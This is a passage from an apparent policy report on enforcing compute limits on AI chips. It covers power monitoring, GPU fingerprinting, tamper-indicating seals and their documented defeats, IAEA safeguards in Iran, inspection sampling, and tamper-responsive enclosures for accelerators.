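A chip still uses electricity when its meter doesn't count the computation, so the energy supplied to the building can reveal a bypass even if every chip's meter looks normal. The electricity company's meter may be outside the data centre, where the chip owner has less opportunity to alter it.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, so at full power the chips would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If the chips' meters recorded only half that many operations but the building used enough electricity for all of them, the owner would have to explain the difference. The explanation could be innocent, because idle chips use power and inefficient programs perform fewer operations with the same energy. A power reading is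 therefore better for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Both pairing and signed readings rely on secret keys inside the hardware. If an owner with a laboratory extracted a chip's key, another device could impersonate the chip while the real one worked somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried instead to identify chips by small manufacturing differences. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used slight speed differences between a GPU's processing units to tell otherwise identical GPUs apart through a web browser.

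In this method, the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Inspectors send the chip a number, called a seed, that sets random delays for the race. The same chip gives a different result for each seed, so the owner can't record one result and repeat it. The inspectors run the test with many seeds before the chip is sold and keep the results. Later they send one of those seeds again and compare the new result with the stored ones.

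Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

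These results are promising but come from a very small group of chips. Even if the error rate stayed at 1.2%, a single check of 32,000 chips would misidentify 384 of them, and the rate could rise because close matches are more likely in a larger group. Tee and Happel expect larger groups to require more runs. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives years of use, transport and changes in temperature. An owner might also find a way to calculate the right answer without the chip, and Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the method before anyone relies on it.

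The test was designed to check a chip's location as well as its identity, by measuring how quickly the answer comes back. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the time has to be very consistent. An unexplained variation of a hundredth of a second could hide a move of up to 1,500 kilometres, because light can travel that distance and back in that time. An owner who made the test run faster could also use the time saved to hide a move.

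A fingerprint could help a regulator confirm that the chip responding to an inspector is the one paired with a particular meter, though it does not count operations. This check would not rely on the key, which the owner may have stolen. For chips already in data centres, inspectors would first have to record the fingerprints on site and be sure they were testing the right chips when they did.

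## Seals and the inspections that check them

A fingerprint can confirm that an inspector has the right chip, but it doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server and changed what surrounds the chip. Regulators usually rely on seals to detect that. Opening a sealed object damages the seal in a way that is meant to be hard to hide, and an inspector who arrives weeks later looks for the damage. The seal doesn't delay the person opening the object or raise an alarm.

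The physicist Roger Johnston led a team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), he rejects the terms "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant" for seals, because many break easily and a seal that nobody could tamper with would have no evidence to preserve. He estimates that Americans install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day, not counting the packaging on food and medicine.

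### Kinds of seal and how to use them

The main kinds differ in what the inspector compares.

| Kind | What opening it changes | What the inspector checks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire, strap or adhesive | The loop or film breaks or tears | Damage and the serial number | Electricity meters, trucks, voting machines |
| Passive fibre-optic loop | The pattern of fibres at the end of the bundle | A new photograph against the original one | Nuclear stores |
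| Electronic | Light pulses stop travelling around the loop | The seal's own record, through a reader | Nuclear stores, valuable cargo |
| Intrinsic surface pattern | The fine texture of the object itself, such as a weld | A new scan against the original one | Casks of spent nuclear fuel |

The audit trail in a petrol pump or a chip's meter is also a kind of electronic seal, but it records changes to settings rather than the opening of the case.

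A seal is of little use without a procedure for handling and inspecting it, which *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) calls the "use protocol". An authority buys the seals and keeps them locked up. It gives each one a number and records which container it closes. Someone fits the seal and checks that it has closed. At each inspection, an official compares the seal with the record and ideally with a genuine seal of the same type. After removing the seal, the authority examines it once more and destroys it. Skipping a step can make the others useless. For example, an official can't use a serial number to detect a substitute seal if nobody recorded the original number.

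### What Los Alamos found

Johnston's team counted a seal as defeated only if someone got past it without leaving evidence that the normal inspection for that seal would detect. Cutting the seal off didn't count, because the inspector would see that it was missing. In 1996, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 designs they studied, in 132 ways. The average defeat took 4.3 minutes and cost $56, and the slowest took just over two hours.

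By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated every one. About half of these protected something critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attempt | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise a method that worked | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

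*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gives the same results, except that the median cost of a further seal is 9 cents.

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but across 393 attacks, each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal showed signs of tampering.

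These times are for a practised person who can already reach the seal. They leave out the work of getting past guards and cameras, and of mastering the method, which often took much longer than devising it. The designs also predate the IAEA's newest seals. Even so, the cost of defeating seals would probably not deter the owner of an AI cluster, so the deterrent would have to be the risk of getting caught. At the average cost of 62 cents per seal, defeating the seals on a cluster with 4,000 sealed server trays would cost about $2,500.

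Johnston found simple and inexpensive countermeasures to about 60% of the attacks, and more complicated ones to another 30%. Most of these countermeasures changed how people fitted and checked the seal rather than the seal itself. He considers a modest seal used with great care better than a sophisticated one used badly.

### Why inspectors miss tampering

At a conference on seals in 2006, Johnston's team showed food and medicine packages to 72 specialists in tamper detection (71 in the later account). A student had tampered with some of the packages quickly, using ordinary tools. The specialists did no better than chance at identifying the tampered packages.

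Consumer packaging is easy to tamper with, so trained inspectors would probably do better with a nuclear seal than the result suggests. But Johnston found similar weaknesses in professional programmes. Few inspectors receive a genuine seal for comparison or learn how people are likely to defeat the type they check. Manufacturers avoid publicising weaknesses because they fear losing sales. Some inspectors also report checks they never made.

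Even an honest, well-equipped inspector can miss signs of tampering. Johnston's *Countermeasures To Perceptual Blindness* describes how people overlook things in plain sight because they are concentrating on something else, do not expect them, or would rather not find them. An inspector who has read 200 matching serial numbers is poorly prepared to notice that the next seal looks slightly wrong. Johnston suggests having one team member watch the whole scene and having magicians demonstrate misdirection to inspectors, though he calls such remedies "largely untested".

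His team also designed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret code and erases it when it detects an opening. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence that someone opened it, so an intruder can try to hide that evidence or fit a fresh seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no evidence to hide and doesn't know what code to put back. A guess at a two-byte code has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. Inspectors who don't know the code in advance must read it from the seal, so reporting it also proves that they made the check.

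The prototypes cost little, and one uses less than $8 of parts. But Johnston and Warner list unsolved problems with battery life, false alarms and keeping the codes secret, and they complain that "nobody is interested in better seals".

### New Jersey's voting machines

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, documented New Jersey's use of seals on voting machines without a good procedure. In 2004 the state closed the machines' ballot cartridges with numbered plastic straps. Poll workers were supposed to write the numbers on the official report, but dozens of reports showed that they forgot about half the time, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. When a number was missing, nobody could later tell whether the strap was still the original one.

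Appel became an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines. After he reported their weaknesses to the court, the judge asked the state how it would protect them. For the November 2008 election, the state kept the strap and added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a cap over a screw, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. Appel had no practical experience with seals, but he found that he could easily defeat all the new ones, and told the court. In January 2009 the state abandoned them and announced another set, he wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker. His 2011 study of the episode concluded that the way the state used seals had not been effective at all.

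The state kept changing the seals, although the main problem was how they were checked. A regulator of AI chips could avoid some of this problem because it would employ full-time inspectors, whereas poll workers handle seals only a few days a year. It could also pay outsiders to attack a seal before buying thousands of them, instead of learning about its weaknesses in court.

Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, adds that the losing side in an election has to trust the seals too. He thinks the parties and the public would need to know the procedure and be able to train their own witnesses to detect tampering, which he doubts is practical. A treaty on AI would create a similar difficulty, since each government would want to understand the seals on the other's chips but would be wary of revealing how inspectors spot a forgery.

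### How the IAEA uses seals

Nuclear inspectors have the most experience using seals in buildings that belong to the party they are inspecting. In 2021, the IAEA verified more than 17,000 seals on nuclear material, important equipment and its own instruments, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Seals save inspectors from repeating measurements. Once inspectors have measured the material in a container, they close it with a seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can assume the contents are unchanged. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If the seal is broken, they have to measure the contents again, and if the material has left the container, they may never find out where it went. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes seals and other containment as one of the most important elements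 of the agency's work.

For decades, IAEA inspectors had to send the agency's standard metal seals back to headquarters to find out whether someone had tampered with them. About two staff examined the returned seals by touch and by eye, and the judgement was partly subjective. A new passive seal that inspectors can verify on site is gradually replacing the metal seal. The IAEA has also begun to introduce a new electronic seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. At some storage sites it has installed laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, so that inspectors do not need a seal on every cask.

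Cameras cover some of the same openings as the seals. If a seal has an unexplained scratch, the recording may show whether someone approached the container. The IAEA has approved a system with two separate layers of containment and surveillance at a spent fuel store in Brazil. Software now helps inspectors review recordings from seven facilities in Canada. Some equipment sends its data straight to headquarters, which has been especially useful in Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some sites. The agency also makes some visits at short notice and on random dates so that operators cannot plan around them.

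*Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) points out that in international inspection, unlike domestic security, the adversary is a state that owns the building and has a state's resources. Inspectors are absent most of the time and may have to watch while the facility's own staff fit or remove the seals. Few seals are designed for an installer who may be trying to cheat. Johnston and colleagues suggest remedies such as keeping used seal parts and "choose or keep", a procedure that typically lets inspectors choose which seal goes on the container and which they take away to examine.

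### The enrichment monitor in Iran

The IAEA has also installed a meter on an activity with an agreed cap. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, to 3.67%. Power stations need a few percent, and weapons typically need about 90%. In early 2016 the IAEA installed an online enrichment monitor at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant.

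The monitor worked from outside the pipe that carried the uranium gas. A detector measured gamma rays from uranium-235 to determine how much of it was in the pipe, and pressure and temperature sensors showed the total amount of gas. Dividing the first amount by the second gave the enrichment. Until then, inspectors had mostly taken samples and sent them to a laboratory, so results could take weeks.

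The monitor could report a violation but not stop one. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in July 2019 Iran openly went above 3.67%. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA data from the monitoring equipment, though the devices kept recording and Iran kept the recordings. By April 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised Iran, the government had 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor removed.

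Nobody had to defeat a seal secretly. The IAEA knew at once that it had lost the equipment, but not what happened afterwards at the places the equipment had covered. It regained some coverage in 2023, when Iran let it install enrichment monitors at two plants after inspectors had found particles enriched to almost 84%, but it could not reconstruct what had happened in between.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July, agreed on a procedure for new inspections in September, and declared that agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

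IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that, a year after the first attacks on Iran, the agency could no longer determine the amount, composition or location of the country's stock of enriched uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms on the day those attacks began, including 441 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. During the months the report covered, inspectors entered only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station. Satellite pictures had shown vehicles near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan that had held some of the most highly enriched material, but not what the vehicles carried.

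The situation had not improved by late November. The IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly urged Iran to readmit inspectors. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Iran had still not given inspectors access to the bombed sites.

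Iran's case shows the limits of the IAEA's approach, which Ansari recommends for AI hardware. Seals and meters promptly revealed that Iran had changed course, but they couldn't make it change back, and other governments disagreed about what to do. In the 524 days between the first attacks and Murphy's report, a chip owner in the same position could have performed up to 5.8 × 10^26 operations on the 32,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, almost six times the limit of 10^26 in those examples. Returning inspectors could count the chips and work out this maximum, but they could not tell how much of it the owner had used unless the meters had survived intact. A cap meant to hold during such a gap in inspections has to stop the chip by itself.

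### How many seals to check

While inspectors do have access, they cannot examine every seal on every visit. The IAEA uses a standard formula to decide how many items to check:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose the owner has tampered with D of N sealed items, and inspectors check a random sample of n. The chance that the sample misses a given tampered item is about 1 − n/N, so the chance that it misses all D is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable risk of missing them all, and solving for n gives n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)).

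Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed accelerators and has tampered with 1,000 of them. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one (β = 0.05) need to check about 299, assuming they recognise every tampered seal they examine. If they recognise only a share q of them, they need to divide that number by q, so they would have to check about 598 if q is one half. If they never recognise tampering, they would find nothing even if they examined all 100,000 seals.

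| Accelerators with tampered seals, out of 100,000 | Inspectors notice all | Inspectors notice half | Inspectors notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 598 | 2,991 |
| 100 | 2,951 | 5,903 | 29,513 |

AI training suits this method better than nuclear material does, because cheating involves many more items. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. An owner with 500 containers of 2 kilograms each would need to empty only four, and inspectors would have to check 264 containers to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. At the speed in the earlier examples, an AI developer would need about 3,200 accelerators to reach the EU AI Act's threshold within 90 days, so inspectors would need to check only 94 of the 100,000 for the same chance.

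The table's figures are too optimistic if inspectors tend to repeat the same mistake, because they were calculated with a separate chance of noticing each tampered seal. An owner would probably use the same method on all the seals, and inspectors who didn't recognise it on the first would not recognise it on the 300th. In that case, training the inspectors or sending a few randomly chosen seals to a laboratory would help more than increasing the sample. A second kind of evidence, such as a camera, would also help. If it gave inspectors a separate 50% chance of noticing each case, they would catch 75% of the cases they checked, and the sample needed would fall from 598 to 399.

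Inspections also produce false alarms. A sample of 299 contains about three tampered seals on average. If inspectors wrongly suspect 2% of the intact ones, they will also raise about six false alarms. In one of Johnston's experiments, volunteers looking for counterfeit impressions of ancient clay seals were wrong almost a third of the time. They suspected far too many genuine impressions, even though they knew counterfeits were rare. A regulator therefore needs a more thorough second test before it accuses anybody.

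*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes applying sampling to the work that chips do. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each one. A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, so inspectors need few samples to find it. If every chip in a secret run kept a readable snapshot, then by the formula above, inspectors would have to check 94 chips out of a million to have a 95% chance of finding a run on 32,000 of them. For a run on 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 2,991.

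A snapshot would reveal something about what a chip had been doing, whereas a seal shows only whether someone has opened the chip's casing. But an owner who could alter the firmware could stop it from saving snapshots, so the chip would still need physical protection. Shavit also relies on tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. Seals have the same limitation, since smuggled accelerators would not be among the 100,000.

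### When to inspect

The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to complete each possible route to a weapon, and it inspects the faster routes more often and more thoroughly. For AI chips, the comparable figure is how long a cluster would take to exceed its limit. The 32,000-chip cluster would take 90 days to perform 10^26 operations and nine days to perform 10^25.

Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days on known dates. An owner who can restore the seals without leaving evidence could start a training run just after one visit and finish it before the next, and the inspectors would find nothing. If the owner cannot restore the seals, inspectors would find the tampering at the next visit, but only after the model had been trained.

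Random visits remove the safe period. If inspectors make an average of v visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within t years is

1 − e^(−vt)

With an average of four visits a year, the chance of a visit during a 90-day run is 63%, and with 12 it is 95%. During a nine-day run, it is only 26% even with 12 visits a year. The chance of detection is lower still, because inspectors may miss the tampering. Visits must also remain a surprise, because an owner with a few days' warning can prepare for them, as the tests of fishing vessels showed.

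For large clusters, a regulator would want electronic seals that report between visits. An owner could easily block an alarm signal, so Johnston and colleagues propose a "Town Crier" method, in which the seal regularly sends a short coded message that all is well and stops when it detects an opening. Only the inspectors know what the next message should be. The messages need no more than a few bits a minute, though owners of isolated sites may object to any signal leaving the building.

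Johnston and Warner advise against paying for a live alarm if nobody can respond immediately. A chip regulator could respond remotely by withholding the next licence until an inspector had checked the seal. If licences lasted a week and the owner held none in reserve, the chips behind an opened seal would stop within seven days, whether or not the owner let an inspector in. But a false alarm from a faulty seal could then halt part of an honest company's training run.

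### Sealing trays, racks and rooms

A seal works best on something that stays closed, such as a cask of spent fuel, but technicians open AI servers often. The following figures are for 32,000 accelerators, with eight in each server tray and four trays in each rack.

| What the seal closes | Seals needed | When honest staff must open it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 4,000 | To repair a part inside that tray | A large number of seals to record and check |
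| Rack | 1,000 | To repair or replace any tray, cable or power supply in it | Each opening exposes 32 accelerators |
| Room | A few | Every day | The seal would rarely stay closed |

A cluster of 32,000 accelerators would have 15 or 16 unexpected interruptions a day if they occurred at the same rate as in Meta's Llama 3 training. If half of them required a technician to open a tray, there would be about eight openings a day, or 2,800 a year. The openings at this one cluster would equal a sixth of the number of seals that the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021.

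Every repair also gives the owner an innocent explanation for a broken seal. If the owner's technicians fitted the replacement, they could alter the tray before closing it. Outside technicians might take bribes, as some tachograph fitters did. An inspector at each repair would solve this, but a large site would need inspectors permanently.

Repairing trays in weekly batches would be cheaper. If technicians left faulty trays switched off and opened them once a week with an inspector present, about 54 trays, or 1.4% of the cluster, would be waiting by the end of the week. The operator could cover the loss with spare trays that inspectors had already sealed. Alternatively, technicians could remove each faulty tray with its seal intact and repair it in a supervised workshop. Inspectors could also check repaired trays more often than the rest, since those would be the easiest to alter without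 arousing suspicion.

Sealing each tray instead of each accelerator hardly changes how many seals inspectors need to check. If an owner has tampered with 1% of 12,500 trays, inspectors need to check 296, almost the same number as for 100,000 separate accelerators. For both trays and racks, the sample size depends mainly on the share of seals tampered with. If the room is sealed instead, inspectors would check every door, but they would learn little from the seals because staff go in and out. They would have to rely on cameras, entry records or something like the IAEA's laser curtain around the racks.

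Sealed trays also leave much of the cluster exposed, including the cables between them, so an owner could connect equipment outside the sealed area without breaking a seal. The seals would therefore have to work alongside the network traffic and power monitoring described earlier. Some proposed designs also make the casing itself react when somebody opens it.

### What inspectors would see

Owners would worry about what inspectors might learn inside a data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, since the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work.

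Seals reveal less to inspectors than most other methods do. An inspector can read a number or scan a surface on the outside of a tray without seeing the data or the model inside. Cameras, by contrast, show the layout of the cables, the number of machines and who works on them. A laser curtain would reveal less than a camera because it does not need to record a picture of the room.

Short-notice visits are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the operator of a military site would want time to cover screens and move documents before letting anyone in. A two-hour delay would matter little if restoring a seal took several days, but Johnston's median time was 43 seconds. Regulators can therefore allow less delay before entry when the seals are weaker.

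The inspectors are a security risk too. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2005 that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its staff, including inspectors with access to sensitive nuclear sites. An inspector in a leading AI company's data centre might be able to sell what they saw for a large sum. Governments could insist on choosing the inspectors themselves, but everyone else would then find the inspectors less credible.

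Shavit's snapshots would be the most sensitive evidence, because they contain parts of the model. Harack and colleagues suggest checking such material in a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could examine it without showing it to either side's inspectors. They expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to visit small data centres as well as the largest ones.

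## Enclosures that detect intrusion and disable the device

Johnston's anti-evidence seal erases a secret code when someone opens it. Banks have long used casings that also erase their contents, in this case the cryptographic keys that protect customers' PINs and payments. Such a casing reacts at once, so it doesn't depend on an inspector who arrives weeks later. An enclosure for a FLOP cap would have to surround a much hotter device than a bank's. It would also have to stop the device from computing, which is harder than protecting the secrets stored in it.

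### How a bank's security module reacts

A bank keeps its cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a small computer, often on a plug-in card, that uses the keys without releasing them. The module has to resist the bank's own staff as well as burglars, because a technician who copied the keys could work out customers' PINs. A capped chip also has to resist insiders, but its owner may want the protection to fail, whereas the bank as a whole wants the module to stay secure.

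The strongest modules have five parts:

1. A mesh of fine electrical conductors surrounds the whole circuit. The lines run so close together that a tool is likely to break or disturb at least one of them.
2. A circuit inside the mesh continually measures its electrical properties, such as resistance or capacitance, and compares them with the expected values.
3. Other sensors look for abnormal temperatures, voltages and radiation, which an attacker could use to make the electronics malfunction. Extreme cold is also a danger because memory chips then hold their contents for longer after losing power.
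4. If a reading leaves the permitted range, the module immediately erases its keys. Engineers call this zeroisation.
5. A battery powers the mesh, the sensors and the key memory while the module is unplugged.

The keys also disappear if the battery runs out. A bank can tolerate this because it keeps protected backups and can load the keys into another module.

Some modules rely on simpler protection. Entrust's product manual *Physical Security* describes the nShield Edge, a small module with a coating of epoxy resin inside a sealed case. Neither the epoxy nor the seal erases anything. The epoxy makes tampering harder and would show signs of it, but nobody can inspect the epoxy without breaking the seal.

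### FIPS 140 and its highest level

The American standard for these modules is FIPS 140, which NIST maintains and independent laboratories test against. It has four security levels. A Level 3 module must resist attempts to reach its keys and must erase them when someone opens a removable cover or door. For Level 4, DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained* quotes the standard as requiring "a complete envelope of protection" and a very high probability of detecting penetration from any direction. A Level 4 module must also cope with temperatures and voltages outside its normal range.

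Very few products reach Level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. By August 2026, NIST's certificate numbers for all levels had reached 5,470, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*. Those numbers include software and expired certificates, so the two figures can't be used to calculate Level 4's exact share.

The count may have changed since, because NIST has been retiring certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the IBM 4767, had already moved to the historical list, and *Certificate #4558*, for the newer IBM 4770, was due to expire on 21 September 2026. Manufacturers have to qualify again under FIPS 140-3, so a certificate can expire even if nobody has found a weakness in the module.

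Petrie and Aarne know of no publicly reported defeat of the current IBM and Private Machines devices, though they are unsure how well the devices would resist an attack by a state. The makers publish little about how the protection works because it relies partly on secrecy. That secrecy would be awkward in a treaty, since each government would want to examine the enclosures before trusting them.

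An enclosure also protects only against physical entry. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, an earlier Level 4 module, through the software commands it accepted, leaving the enclosure intact. They needed a bank insider's access and about $1,000 of equipment, and IBM later changed the software. The equivalent target in a capped chip is the software that accepts licences, which an owner can reach without opening anything.

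### Certified payment terminals

Card terminals in shops have to protect PINs too, and they are far more exposed to strangers than a module in a bank's computer room. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, both certified as tamper-resistant. They found that someone with physical access, basic technical skills and cheap equipment could obtain customers' card details and PINs from either.

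Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but the way the physical, cryptographic and procedural protections were combined left some sensitive data exposed. Testing each protection separately could easily miss this kind of fault.

The study also criticised the incentives behind certification. Manufacturers typically chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, so a laboratory known to be strict risked losing business. Evaluation reports were often secret, so outsiders could not check the work.

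Both mistakes could recur with AI chips. A Level 4 enclosure around the meter would achieve little if the throttling circuit lay outside it, or if the accelerator had an unprotected connection to the rest of the cluster. A regulator would have to test the entire path from the arithmetic units to the off-switch, and it should choose the testing laboratory itself.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

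A battery adds weight, wears out and has to keep working while the device is in storage or transit. Vincent Immler and colleagues developed an enclosure that protects a device without one, which they described in *B-TREPID* (2018) and *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019). Immler also co-wrote the report by O'Gara and colleagues.

The design uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns small manufacturing differences into a secret number. No two meshes have the same capacitances, even from the same production line. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for broken or touching lines, then measures the capacitances, calculates a key from them and uses the key to decrypt its software. If someone has damaged the mesh, the changed measurements produce the wrong key. The device doesn't need to store the key while it is off, so it has nothing to erase.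 Once it is running, the same circuit can monitor the mesh and delete the key if anything changes.

The later paper reports measurements on 115 covers made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology, along with physical attacks and environmental tests. The team aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, one level below the best battery-powered modules.

Petrie and Aarne point out that calculating the key may take seconds, but the device must react to some attacks within milliseconds, so the enclosure still needs active sensors while the device is running. They also note that the key passes through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, so the enclosure must keep attackers away from those circuits.

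Another difficulty is that temperature affects the measurements. The calculation has to tolerate normal variation to produce the same key every time, but the more variation it tolerates, the more damage may go undetected. This tradeoff would be harder to manage in an accelerator that alternates between idling and full power than in a small module at a steady temperature.

### Listening for intruders with radio waves

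*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), by Paul Staat and colleagues, describes a system that detects intrusion with radio waves instead of a mesh. One antenna sends radio waves through a metal case, and another receives them after they bounce off the walls and components. The received signal depends on the shape of everything inside, so it changes if someone opens the case or puts an object into it.

The team tested this in 19-inch servers, the standard width for data-centre equipment, with a machine that inserted metal needles at precise positions.

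| Conditions | Thinnest needle reported | Depth at which the system detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.1 mm | 16 mm |
| Running server, over 10 days | 1 mm | 40 mm |

The gap between the two rows matters for an AI server because moving fans and temperature changes also alter the signal. In a running server, the system could reliably detect a fairly large intrusion, but a fine mesh should respond to much smaller ones. Petrie and Aarne add that the tests used only metallic probes, so it is unclear how well the system would detect other materials.

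Radio sensing uses the server's own metal case as the boundary, so a manufacturer need not wrap every circuit board. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to protect AI models from the most capable state attackers, already calls for shielded racks around the systems that process the most sensitive models. These racks are meant to stop radio signals from leaking out and do not react to tampering, but they would also keep outside signals from disturbing a radio sensor.

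### Getting the heat out

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure has to let this heat out without giving an intruder a way in. The required flow of coolant is

V = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat, ρ the density of the coolant, c its specific heat (how much energy warms a kilogram by one degree) and ΔT how much it warms up on the way through. If the coolant may warm by 10 °C, one B200 needs about 100 litres of air every second, or 1.7 litres of water every minute. Air-cooled enclosures therefore need large openings, while liquid-cooled ones need only narrow pipes.

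For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam. Air could pass through, but the foam would block any straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor could detect changes to its shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could cross the boundary through a similar layer. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant crosses the boundary. The drawbacks are an extra temperature difference between the loops and an additional pump that technicians can't reach.

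A much smaller enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooler, with only the cooler outside. Here the protective layer must conduct all the heat. The temperature difference across it is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where d is the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Suppose the 1,200 watts spread evenly over 16 square centimetres of silicon. A plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre-kelvin, would need a difference of about 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. For a layer of silicon of the same thickness, the difference would be about half a degree, plus whatever the bond between the layers added. This rules out the flexible plastic meshes of bank modules for that position, but not a second piece of silicon.

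AMD has announced a product that works this way. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, November 2026) reports that the company bonds a protection die with sensors to the back of the main die, covering it completely. The chip will not start if someone has removed or tampered with the protection die. It also has two kinds of detector for voltage disturbances. AMD expects to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. It has not released test results.

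The Versal chips are for defence, infrastructure, networking and financial equipment, not large-scale AI training. Their maximum speed, 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, is less than a fifth of an H100's. In a FLOP cap, they would be better suited to serve as the guarantee processor, which needs strong protection but much less computing power than the accelerator.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

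The enclosure could surround a single chip, an accelerator board, a server tray or a whole rack. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes two current NVIDIA systems, a server with eight accelerators and a liquid-cooled rack with 72.

How often someone needs to open the enclosure depends largely on how many accelerators it holds. Cankaya and colleagues used Meta's record of the Llama 3 training to make a rough estimate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a single accelerator would run for an average of 5.7 years before such a failure.

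| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Average time between failures | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 5.7 years | Protection from early in the supply chain | The layer must carry all the heat; the chipmaker has to cooperate |
| Board | 1 | 5.7 years | Covers the memory and other nearby parts | Needs a new design for each type of board |
| Tray | 8 | 8.6 months | Fits standard dimensions | One breach exposes eight accelerators |
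| Rack | 72 | 29 days | Quickest to design | Large surface, frequent repairs, 72 accelerators exposed at once |

Using larger enclosures also means an attacker has fewer of them to defeat. A cluster of 32,000 accelerators has 4,000 trays of eight but only about 445 racks of 72. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour layers, such as a protected chip inside a protected tray, because the outer layer makes it harder to get the necessary tools close to the inner one.

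Anything that crosses an enclosure's boundary needs its own protection. If each chip has its own enclosure, this includes the data cables between neighbouring chips. Encryption can provide much of that protection. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, presented in January 2026, encrypts traffic on all links between its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. With such encryption, a designer could leave the cables outside the enclosures without exposing the data.

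### What a sealed rack does to maintenance

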